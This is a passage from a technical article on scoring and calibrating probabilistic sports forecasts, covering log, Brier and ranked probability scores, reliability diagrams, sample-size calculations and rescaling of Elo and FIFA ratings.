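The same difference measures betting profit. MacKay describes Kelly betting, which chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of the gambler's money. If a bookmaker offers even odds and the gambler believes the chance of winning is 60%, the Kelly stake is 20% of the gambler's money. A win multiplies that money by 1.2, which is 0.6/0.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, which is 0.4/0.5. The logarithm of the multiplier is the gambler's advantage over the bookmaker in log score. This assumes the bookmaker takes no margin, but real bookmakers do.

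*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explores comparing models with proper scores other than the log score. These are typically less statistically efficient but easier to compute or more robust, for example to a few bizarre results.

### Wins, draws and losses

A football match can end in a win, draw or loss. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three probabilities, while the log score uses only the probability given to the actual result. Scores that use only that probability are called local. With three or more outcomes, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper scores that are local.

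In an example from MacKay, Brazil beat Ghana. One forecaster gave probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for a Brazil win, draw and loss, and another gave (0.55, 0.45, 0). The second gave the actual result more probability and gets the better log score, 0.598 against 0.693. But the first gets the better Brier score, 0.380 against 0.405, because it split the remaining probability more evenly between the two results that didn't happen. MacKay considers this rather unfair.

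The ranked probability score (RPS) also takes account of the order of the outcomes. It compares cumulative probabilities, with the outcomes listed as home win, draw and away win:

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{(F_1-O_1)^2+\dots+(F_{r-1}-O_{r-1})^2}{r-1},$$

where *r* is the number of outcomes, $F_i$ is the total probability given to the first *i* outcomes in the list, and $O_i$ is 1 if the result was one of them and 0 if not.

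Suppose the home side wins, and two forecasters had given probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for a home win, draw and away win. Both gave the home win 50%, so both have a log score of 0.693. Both also have a Brier score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. The ranked probability score (RPS) uses cumulative probabilities, which should both have been 1 after the home win. The first forecaster's were 0.5 and 0.8, for an RPS of (0.25 + 0.04)/2, or 0.145. The second forecaster's were 0.5 and 0.7, for an RPS of (0.25 + 0.09)/2, or 0.170. The first forecaster has the lower, better RPS because they put more of the remaining 50% on the draw, which is closer to a home win than an away win is.

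With three outcomes, the RPS is half of what the Brier score would be without the draw's term. The first cumulative error is the error in the home-win probability, and the second is the error in the away-win probability with its sign reversed. Probability wrongly placed on a draw is therefore penalized only through the errors it causes in the other two probabilities. The RPS is strictly proper because it is an average of two Brier scores, one for a home win and one for an away win, and those two probabilities determine the probability of a draw. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) points out that the RPS is the same as the Brier score when there are two outcomes. The dispute over the RPS therefore matters only for sports with draws.

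### The case for the RPS

The RPS became popular in football after Constantinou and Fenton argued for it in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012). Because an away side trailing by one goal needs one goal to draw and two to win, they conclude that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is, and that a score should reflect this. They reviewed nine earlier studies that had scored football forecasts, and none had used such a score.

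They supported the argument with five invented matches, each with two forecasts, α and β. They considered α the better forecast in every match. The table shows which forecast each rule favours.

| Match and result | α | β | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, home win | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | α | α | α |
| 2, home win | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | α | α | α |
| 3, draw | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | tie | α | α |
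| 4, home win | (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) | tie | tie | α |
| 5, home win | (0.57, 0.33, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | β | β | α |

Only the RPS agrees with Constantinou and Fenton in all five matches. Match 5 is the most contentious, since β gave the home win a higher probability than α did. Constantinou and Fenton defend α by imagining a gambler who bets that the home side won't lose. That bet pays out after a home win or a draw, which α gave a total probability of 90% and β gave 80%.

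### Wheatcroft's objection

Wheatcroft (2021) argues in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that these examples can't show which forecast is better, because one result doesn't reveal the true probabilities. If the home side's real chance of winning match 1 was 90%, β was the perfect forecast even though the home side won.

Wheatcroft also argues that a gambler who wants to bet on the home side not losing should score forecasts of that event separately. In match 5, α would get a better RPS than β even if a home win were certain, despite giving the home win less probability. Moving three percentage points of α's forecast from the draw to the away win would give β the better score, so α's advantage is rather arbitrary.

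Wheatcroft's 2019 preprint describes two simulations that measure how quickly each score identifies the better forecaster. In the first, each match result came from α or β with equal probability. A perfect forecaster always stated the distribution the result came from, and an imperfect one always stated the other. For each of the five pairs, Wheatcroft estimated how often each score gave the perfect forecaster the better average after *n* matches.

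The log score did best on pairs 1 and 5 for most values of *n*, slightly best on pair 2, and usually best on pair 3 after more than three matches. On pair 4, the log and Brier scores performed similarly and the RPS was clearly worse. Wheatcroft shows the results as graphs, but the gap on pair 4 can be calculated. The log and Brier scores need about 105 matches to pick the perfect forecaster 95% of the time, and the RPS needs about 170. Home wins make up 60% of the results and are equally likely under both forecasts, so they don't help identify the right one. They still change the RPS, which adds noise.

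The second simulation used more realistic probabilities, derived from bookmakers' odds for the top five English divisions since 2005–06. (The text gives 39,343 matches, but the table in the appendix adds up to 32,820.) For each simulated match, Wheatcroft drew one set of probabilities as the truth and generated a result from it. Wheatcroft then drew the imperfect forecast from the other sets whose three probabilities differed from the truth by less than δ on average, with δ set to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1.

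At the two smallest values of δ, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. At the two largest values, the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly, and the log score still tended to do better than both.

The log score was almost certain to succeed. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the best possible method is to choose whoever gave the results the higher probability. Apart from ties, the log score does this. The simulations do show that accounting for the order of outcomes, as the RPS does, doesn't help in this situation, and that the RPS can waste a lot of data.

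Real forecasters are all somewhat wrong, though, and Wheatcroft leaves that case for future work. Constantinou and Fenton have a better argument there than their examples suggest. A home win is evidence about the teams' strength, although Wheatcroft says it reveals little or nothing about the chances of a draw or an away win. Suppose the home side is equally likely to be 200 Elo points stronger than the visitors, equal to them, or 200 points weaker, and equal teams draw a third of their games. In the draw-margin model described earlier, a home win then lowers the away side's expected chance of winning a rematch on the same terms from 36% to 26%, but leaves the chance of a draw at about 28%. So if neither of two forecasts is exactly right, a home win is some reason to favour the one that gave the away side a lower chance. This doesn't show that the RPS gives that evidence the right weight.

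Football forecasters have not settled on a scoring rule. The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge ranked entries by average RPS over 206 matches, according to *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024). *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) keeps the RPS as its main score because the outcomes are ordered. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) cites Wheatcroft's objection to the RPS and reports both scores.

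*A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) uses log loss as its main score, calculated as the average of three yes-or-no log scores, one for each outcome. A forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.637 on this version and 1.099 on the usual one. The RPS also has variants, such as the one in the scoringrules documentation, which omits the division by *r* − 1 and so doubles the football values. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas and the matches are the same.

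### Choosing a rule

For games with two outcomes, the log score is the best default. It measures both the evidence for one model over another and betting value, and it heavily penalizes extreme overconfidence. The Brier score is a good alternative when a single strange result or data error shouldn't decide the comparison, and it is easy to split into calibration and other parts.

The log score should usually be the main score for football too. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including it, partly because proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts in different orders. The RPS is worth adding if decisions based on the forecasts mainly depend on whether a team wins or avoids defeat. It is a poor choice if the draw itself matters, for example to someone betting on draws, because it has no separate term for the draw. Counting correct picks is useful only for comparison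 with older work.

No scoring rule makes small improvements easy to detect. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of 75% and another is always two percentage points off. Their Brier scores differ by an expected 0.0004 per game, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.017 per game. The expected total difference therefore reaches two standard deviations only after about 7,500 games. The number is about the same for the log score. For errors of ten percentage points in even games, MacKay calculates that it takes 400 games.

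### Why competitions reward dishonest forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the win probabilities they actually believe. In a competition, though, people usually want to finish first, and the forecast with the best expected score may not give them the best chance of doing that.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen. By stating 95% instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of the prize, by their own estimate, from 20% to 80%.

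The log-score leaderboard has led to this behaviour in the annual contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modelled the other entries as well as the games, simulated 10,000 leaderboards, and chose the entries that most often finished in the top five, the prize-winning places. In an interview reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that submitting the posterior mean would have given a 15% chance of a prize, compared with 25% for the two optimised entries.

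Lopez describes a cruder strategy in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*. Lopez and a partner won the first contest, in 2014, and Lopez estimates that giving one first-round upset a probability of 100% would have raised their chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. If the upset didn't happen, their score would be infinite, but the contest pays only the top few, so finishing last is no worse than finishing tenth. They chose not to do it. Lopez says a team called BAYZ did pick upsets, finishing third in 2016 and near the bottom in the next two contests.

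Forecasters in the lead have the opposite incentive, to be cautious. In a World Cup competition at the University of York, MacKay was ahead with a few games left and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance. This prevents late changes of tactics, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The forecasters in Witkowski and colleagues' example also submit in advance, and exaggerating still improves their chances of winning.

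Even when everyone enters honest probabilities, the winner of a forecasting contest may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate ones scored higher by luck. The effect depends on contestants making independent errors, which Aldous considers unrealistic. It was also weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors.

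Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters and scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of winning is (1 + their own score − the other's score) / 2. This chance increases linearly with the forecaster's own score, so honesty is again the best strategy.

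A single lottery, however, is nearly a coin toss. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the two forecasters' chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5% if the event happens. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1.

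## How can you tell whether win probabilities are calibrated?

Win probabilities are calibrated if teams given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A good average score doesn't show this, but you can check it directly by grouping games with similar forecasts and counting the wins. A reliability diagram does this across the whole range of forecasts by plotting each group's win rate against its average forecast. Calibrated forecasts give points close to the diagonal. If a forecaster is overconfident, the points for favourites fall below the diagonal and those for underdogs lie above it.

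Each game should be entered in the diagram once, for example from the home team's side. Entering both teams doubles the number of data points without adding information, because one team's win is the other's loss, and makes the margins of error too small by a factor of √2.

### How the bins change the verdict

Suppose 100 favourites were each given a 68% chance of winning and 62 of them won, while another 100 were each given a 72% chance and 78 won. If a calibration plot uses one bin from 60% to 70% and another from 70% to 80%, the first point lies six percentage points below the diagonal and the second lies six points above it. If it uses a single bin from 65% to 75%, the same 200 games produce one point exactly on the diagonal, because the average forecast is 70% and 140 favourites won.

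Diagrams of real forecasts can be just as unstable. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and the diagram changes drastically depending on whether it uses 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins.

A calibration diagram can make well-calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated if it plots each bin at its midpoint instead of its average forecast. *Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) plots ten equal-width bins at their midpoints for four American leagues. In baseball, the betting market gave 650 home teams a chance between 70% and 80%, but only three a chance between 80% and 90%, so most of the 650 were probably close to 70%. If their average forecast was 72% and they won 72% of their games, the diagram would still plot them at 75%, three percentage points below the diagonal.

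Another option is to give every bin the same number of games. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) does this for the win probabilities that ESPN updates during basketball games. It divides 1,213 games into ten bins and widens each bin's margin of error to allow for ten comparisons at once. ESPN's forecasts generally passed. But with about 121 games in a bin, the margin for a 75% favourite is about 11 points either way, so a forecaster who said 76% when the true probability was 70% would usually pass too.

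### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true win rate never falls as the forecast rises. The method merges neighbouring groups of games whenever their win rates are in the wrong order. Here is how it works on 400 invented games:

| Forecast for the favourite | Games | Wins | Win rate after merging |
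|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 65% | 100 | 62 | 61% |
| 75% | 100 | 60 | 61% |
| 85% | 100 | 78 | 78% |

The 75% favourites won less often than the 65% favourites, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both the combined win rate of 61%. In real data almost every game has a different forecast, so the method starts with each game as a separate group, whose win rate is 0 or 1, and keeps merging until the win rates never fall as the forecasts rise. The remaining groups are the bins, and the forecaster has no settings to choose.

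In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, this method estimated the true win rates more accurately than fixed bins or equal-count bins at every sample size. When forecasts can take any value, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of games, so halving the error takes eight times as many games.

To show how far luck alone could move the curve, Dimitriadis and colleagues add consistency bands. They assume the forecasts are right and the games are independent, simulate new results from the forecasts many times, and redraw the curve each time. A real curve outside the bands is evidence of miscalibration.

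### Splitting the Brier score

The merged win rates also split the Brier score into three parts. The forecaster scores the same games three times: with the original forecasts ($S_X$), with the merged win rates in their place ($S_C$), and with the overall win rate as the forecast for every game ($S_R$). Then

$$S_X=\underbrace{(S_X-S_C)}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{(S_R-S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{S_R}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

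Calibration error is the improvement available from correcting the probabilities. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts gain by separating likely winners from unlikely ones. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the results, so it is the same for every forecaster. In the 400 games, favourites won 63% overall:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty |
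|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2315 | 0.0073 | 0.0089 | 0.2331 |
| Always 63% | 0.2331 | 0 | 0 | 0.2331 |
| Model after correction | 0.2242 | 0 | 0.0089 | 0.2331 |

A better score doesn't prove better calibration. A constant 63% forecast is calibrated and the original model isn't, but the model scores better because its discrimination outweighs its calibration error.

Some of the measured calibration error is always due to chance, because the merged win rates follow the noise in the results. Even a perfectly calibrated model with these four forecasts would have a measured error of up to about 0.002 on average.

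An older method of splitting the score, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, groups forecasts into bins, and its parts add up exactly to the score only when the forecasts take a few distinct values. In the isotonic version, the parts always add up and are never negative. It also works for the log score.

Calibration error can also outweigh good discrimination. In the Niamey data, the European weather centre's forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better than a forecast based on past climate (discrimination of 0.044 against 0.032). But their calibration error was larger (0.066 against 0.022), so their Brier score was worse (0.266 against 0.234).

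Something similar seems to have happened in American football. *Predictability in Major League Sports* fitted a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood to each season's earlier games and forecast the rest. Over 2,124 NFL games from 17 seasons, the model picked the winner 63.2% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.245. Giving each of the same picks a 63.2% chance would have scored better, at 0.632 × 0.368, or 0.233. So the model's probabilities were miscalibrated, probably because short records made them overconfident. The 63.2% was known only afterwards, but giving each pick a 60% chance would have scored 0.234.

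*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates calibration error from the information a forecast discards. Recalibrating win probabilities can remove the calibration error but can't restore the lost information, because games with the same original forecast still get the same corrected one.

### The calibration slope

The calibration slope condenses much of the reliability diagram into one number. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) gives the usual formula:

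$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where *q* is the forecast. Logistic regression on past forecasts and results estimates the intercept α and the slope β. Calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are overconfident, and one above 1 means they are too cautious. If *q* is the home team's chance, a negative intercept suggests that the forecasts favour home teams too much.

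For Elo forecasts, the log odds on the right-hand side are the rating gap divided by 174, so the slope is the number by which the forecaster should multiply the gaps. In Szczecinski's simulations, the best fits came from dividing the gaps by 1.13 and 1.45, which correspond to slopes of 0.88 and 0.69.

The 400 invented games have a slope of 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.10. The intercept is fixed at zero because the table lists only favourites. Applying this slope lowers a forecast of 85% to about 75%.

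A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration. *X-CAL* (2021), a paper on survival models in medicine, constructs badly calibrated forecasts whose calibration curves still give a straight-line fit with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. In sport, a model that was too confident about newcomers and too cautious about veterans could have an overall slope of 1.

### How many games does a comparison need?

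Suppose a favourite's true chance is *p* = 70.2%, the forecast that allows for regression to the mean in the earlier example, and the plug-in forecast is *q* = 76.0%. The expected log-score loss from using the plug-in forecast is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}=0.702\ln\frac{0.702}{0.760}+0.298\ln\frac{0.298}{0.240}=0.0088$$

per game, which means that the right forecast gives the actual results about 0.9% more probability per game.

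Luck is much larger than this in any one game. The plug-in forecast scores 0.079 better than the right one when the favourite wins and 0.216 worse when it loses, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.135. Over *n* independent games, the expected total difference is 0.0088*n* and its standard deviation is 0.135√*n*. The first is twice the second when

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.135}{0.0088}\right)^2\approx 950.$$

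For small errors, 16*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*)² is a good approximation, and it gives about 1,000. The table gives exact results for other cases with a plug-in forecast of 76.0%. The last column shows the number of games after which the favourites' win rate should be two standard errors below 76.0%.

| Right forecast | Why it differs from 76.0% | Expected loss per game | Games for a score comparison | Games for a win-rate check |
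|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.2% | Both players have an RD of 50 | 0.0002 | about 50,000 | about 13,000 |
| 74.1% | Both have an RD of 100 (Glicko's forecast) | 0.0010 | about 8,400 | about 2,100 |
| 70.2% | Regression to the mean, *K* = 60 | 0.0088 | about 950 | about 250 |
| 68.7% | Both have an RD of 200 | 0.0137 | about 610 | about 160 |

Checking the win rate takes only about a quarter as many games as comparing log scores. If favourites have a true 70.2% chance of winning, the correct forecast gets a better log score than the plug-in forecast whenever favourites win less than 73.2% of the games. That threshold is roughly halfway between the two forecasts, so comparing scores means detecting a difference about half as large as the gap between them, which takes about four times as many games.

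The estimates of 950 and 8,400 games are optimistic. They assume that every game has a favourite by 200 Elo points, that one forecast is exactly right, and that the games are independent. Games between equal teams add no information because both forecasts are 50%, so a league where half the games are like this needs twice as many. At these sample sizes, the difference between the forecasts reaches two standard errors only on average, so a single study has about a 50% chance of reaching that threshold. An 80% chance takes about 1,900 games instead of 950, and about 17,000 instead of 8,400, compared with 380 in a Premier League season.

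### Testing the difference between two forecasters

Forecasters should compare scores game by game on the same games, because much of the luck then cancels out. If the 70.2% and 76.0% forecasts were scored on two separate sets of games, each set would need about 22,000 games instead of 950.

Yeh and colleagues use a confidence interval for paired differences from *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012). For the Brier score, if two forecasters give probabilities $a_i$ and $b_i$ for game *i*, a cautious 95% interval for the average difference over *N* games is

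$$\text{observed average difference}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

The margin depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. It is conservative because it is calculated as if every game were evenly matched, which is when luck has the most influence.

The interval is valid only if each forecast uses only information available before the game. It would be wrong for ratings calculated from a whole season and tested on that season's games. The two forecasts must also remain different. This condition can fail when they come from the same model with and without its uncertainty, because they become almost identical as more games are recorded.

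With this method, Yeh and colleagues found that ESPN's forecasts beat several naive ones but were not significantly better than a simple logistic regression on pre-game strength and the current score.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one check at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every game and stops when the interval first excludes zero will declare a false winner much more than 5% of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, solve this with confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that have a 95% probability of all being correct, however many times someone checks.

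Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds. The market's average Brier score was better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The sequence showed a clear advantage only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. Brier scores suit the method because they are bounded. For the log score, which can be infinite, Choe and Ramdas use a rescaled version.

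Sequential tests can also test different hypotheses. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every case. Rejecting that claim shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas test the average difference over time. A model that tracks uncertainty might be better in August and no different by May, so the first test could detect its advantage when the second does not.

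### Games that share a team or a result

Most sports data contain fewer independent results than rows. In-game forecasts are the extreme case, because every forecast made during a game has the same final result. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect with a simplified version of American football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random on each play. This let them calculate the true win probability at every moment.

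One simulation study trained a machine-learning model on 4,101 simulated games of 56 plays each, about the size of the real NFL data from 16 seasons. The 229,656 plays were only as useful as about 128,000 plays with independent results, or 56% of the total.

Standard margins of error were also too small. Brill and colleagues used the bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of the data and measures how much its estimates vary. When they resampled individual plays, their 90% intervals contained the true win probability only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and resampling games and then plays within them raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to draw only 35% as many games in each resample, which widened the average interval from 4.2 to 6.3 percentage points. They could choose that percentage only because they knew the true probabilities.

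The study is about errors in estimating a model, so its percentages don't carry over directly to comparisons of scores. But it shows why someone scoring in-game forecasts should treat each game, not each play, as the unit.

Pregame forecasts for different games can involve the same team but don't share a result, so dependence between them is a milder problem. The paired interval can still describe the games already played, because it allows each forecast to depend on earlier results, but it can be too narrow for predicting which forecaster will do better next season. If a model misjudges one team, the error can affect all 38 of that team's games. For groups of 38 games whose score differences have a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of the average is 1 + 37 × 0.02, or 1.74, times as large as it would be with independent games. The number of games needed would then rise from 950 to about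 1,650. Testing over several seasons and resampling whole seasons gives a more realistic margin of error, although ten seasons provide only ten units to resample.

### Early seasons and new players

Ignoring uncertainty should cause the largest errors where records are short, and a diagram of all games together can hide those errors. Suppose that in half of the games with a 200-point favourite, both players' strengths are known exactly and the favourite wins 76.0% of the time. In the other half, both players have an RD of 200 and the favourite wins 68.7% of the time. A forecast of 72.4% for every favourite lies on the diagonal, but it is almost four percentage points too low for the first group and almost four too high for the second. Splitting the games by RD reveals both errors.

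Errors in a plug-in forecast, which treats ratings as exact, are easiest to detect when players have short records. It takes about 160 games for a win-rate check to show that a plug-in forecast of 76.0% is wrong when both players have a rating deviation (RD) of 200, but about 13,000 games when both RDs are 50.

*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) reports log scores for the opening games of each season, about eight per team, separately from scores for the second half. The split is sensible, but ten Premier League seasons contain only 800 such opening games, too few for a score comparison to reliably detect even an error of 5.8 percentage points.

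Calibration can also be checked separately for new players. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) compared tennis ratings that update each player's uncertainty with ratings that hold it constant. Among 93 new players with more than 20 matches, updating gave more correct picks for 23, fewer for 15, and the same number for 55. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 15 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison is also a weak test of the probabilities because it counts only correct picks.

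Calibration checks can also find errors that barely affect log loss. The football study *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* points out that most matches take place within one league, so rating a whole league too high raises log loss only slightly. It therefore compares actual with expected scores for teams that have just changed leagues, counting a draw as half a win. Relegated teams scored 0.021 less per match than expected in their first season in the lower league, and teams new to a league scored 0.006 more. The shortfall for relegated teams equals about 15 Elo points in an even match.

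An average difference like this shows which groups the model rates too high or too low, but it can miss overconfidence. If a model overrates half the newcomers and underrates the other half by the same amount, the average difference is zero. Estimating a separate calibration slope for newcomers would show the overconfidence.

The groups should depend only on facts known before each game, such as the number of games played or the RD. Selecting players who later turned out to be strong would make almost any forecast look too cautious. It also helps to choose a few groups in advance, because about one in twenty calibrated groups will differ from their forecasts by more than two standard errors by chance.

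## Can point strengths be corrected without a posterior?

A forecaster who finds that favourites win too rarely can often fix much of the problem without a posterior distribution. The simplest repair keeps the published ratings and divides every rating gap by a number estimated from past results, which is a practical use of the calibration slope. Another pulls the strengths themselves towards the average before forecasting. Both are easy to apply and still use a single number for each competitor, so a full model of uncertainty should have to outperform them, not just the raw Elo formula.

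### Rescaling the gap

In the 2011 article on ChessBase, Sonas estimated such a factor from 1.54 million games that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. Favourites with a 240-point lead scored about 76%, which the Elo formula predicts for a 200-point lead, and those with a 180-point lead scored about 70%, which it predicts for 150. The ratio of 6 to 5 held throughout the data, and the Elo curve matched the results closely once Sonas multiplied every rating gap by 5/6. That is the same as dividing by 1.2, although Szczecinski quotes Sonas's factor as about 1.25.

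The factor of 1.2 didn't stay right for long. Sonas (2013), in *Sonas: Overall review of the FIDE rating system*, split the games by the players' level, and Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, looked at the most recent five years. Converting the scores into factors gives:

| Games | Score of 200-point favourites | Divide the gap by |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010, all players | 72% | 1.20 |
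| 2013 review, both players rated 2200 or higher | close to 76% | about 1 |
| 2013 review, both players below 2200 | 71% | 1.29 |
| Five years before 2024, all players | 68% | 1.53 |

In 2023, dividing the rating gap by 1.2 would still have given a 200-point favourite an expected score of 72%, four percentage points too high. Sonas attributes this error to newcomers whose first ratings were too low. They took points from established players, who then took points from others, and this stretched the rating list downwards.

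In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) had to allow for the same drift when analysing 7.7 million games from January 2016 to April 2023. To make the old ratings comparable, Milvang multiplied each rating's distance below 2000 by a factor that fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the period. A forecaster therefore needs to re-estimate the factor regularly, preferably for each level of play.

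Chess forecasts also need a draw probability, which the Elo formula doesn't provide. Milvang fitted separate curves for a White win and a Black win and let both shift with the players' average rating. For two players rated 1500, the model gives a 43% chance of a White win, 39% of a Black win and 18% of a draw. For two players rated 2400, the chances are 30% for White, 21% for Black and 49% for a draw. The best-fitting scale for White's wins also varied, from 320 to 444 points, but Milvang used 370 for all players. This simplification makes little difference to the forecasts. For games with an average rating of 2150, using 444 instead would lower the winning chance of a 200-point favourite with White from 64% to 61%.

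### Correct the forecast, not the rating formula

Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, argues that putting the corrected curve into the rating update as well can't work, because the ratings would change and the problem would return. If the formula expects less from a 200-point lead, favourites gain more points than before, and their leads grow until results and expectations balance again.

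Szczecinski's formulas show how much of the problem would return. In the simulated league with a *K* of 60, the forecaster should divide rating gaps by 1.41. Building that factor into the update has the same effect as lowering *K* to about 43 and multiplying all the ratings by 1.41. The smaller *K* removes some noise, but the wider gaps would still have to be divided by about 1.29.

FIDE changed the ratings themselves instead. In March 2024 it raised every rating below 2000 by two fifths of its distance from 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. Sonas had tested the idea by replaying the games of 2022 and 2023 as if the change had happened in January 2022. In that test, the change removed about two thirds of the favourites' shortfall, and a change half as large removed about one third. Some shortfall remained, mainly because ratings above 2000 stayed the same.

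Compressing the ratings once also doesn't remove the cause of the widening gaps. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reports that the average rating kept falling after March 2024. This is a reason to keep checking the gaps, though it doesn't by itself show that they are widening again.

### What rescaling gains in simulations

Szczecinski fits the scale and the home advantage together, using the same logistic regression that gives the calibration slope. The slope multiplies the rating gap, and the intercept is the home advantage.

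With a *K* of 20, the average log score in the simulated league was 0.59 to two decimal places with or without the correction. A rough calculation puts the gain at about 0.001 per game, which would take thousands of games to detect. With a *K* of 60, the correction improved the score from 0.62 to 0.60.

Szczecinski also simulated a league in which equal players draw a quarter of their games. The forecasts use ratings from the ordinary Elo update, and the corrections come from earlier games than the ones scored:

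| Forecast | Log score, *K* = 20 | Log score, *K* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 1.118 | 1.161 |
| Draw rate and home advantage from past results | 0.990 | 1.017 |
| The same, with a fitted scale | 0.989 | 1.004 |
| Everything fitted together | 0.987 | 1.003 |
| True strengths known | 0.976 | 0.976 |

The conventional model is very poor because it uses the 50% draw rate between equal players that the Elo curve implies, which is twice the true rate here. Its win, draw and loss probabilities therefore make draws seem far too likely.

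The last two rows show what rescaling can't fix. Even after the best rescaling, ratings with a *K* of 60 forecast worse than ratings with a *K* of 20, because rescaling corrects exaggerated probabilities but doesn't remove luck from the ratings. The remaining shortfall against the true strengths is 0.011 for a *K* of 20 and 0.027 for a *K* of 60. A better estimate of strength could recover only part of that shortfall, because any method has to learn the strengths from results.

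### The test on FIFA's ranking

Szczecinski then applied the corrections to the official ratings of men's national teams, using data on 5,719 matches from June 2018 to July 2024. Szczecinski estimated the corrections from matches between November 2020 and November 2022 and tested them on the roughly 1,700 matches after that. The table also shows the probabilities each model implies for a team rated 200 points above its opponent on neutral ground.

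| Forecast | Log score | Draw between equal teams | 200-point favourite: win, draw, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 0.998 | 50% | 47%, 43%, 10% |
| Draw rate from past results | 0.904 | 22% | 58%, 20%, 22% |
| Home advantage added | 0.894 | 22% | 58%, 20%, 22% |
| Scale fitted as well | 0.893 | 22% | 66%, 18%, 16% |
| Everything fitted together | 0.891 | 27% | 64%, 22%, 14% |

Nearly 90% of the improvement came from a realistic draw rate. Home advantage, which the full fit puts at about 108 FIFA points, accounted for most of the rest. Adding a fitted scale improved the score by only 0.001, which could easily be luck in 1,700 matches.

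The large total gain is therefore weak evidence about uncertainty in strength. Szczecinski calls the conventional model a straw man, and few football forecasters would assume that equal teams draw half their matches. The test also doesn't include a forecast averaged over a posterior, so it can't show how close forecasts from the corrected ratings come to one.

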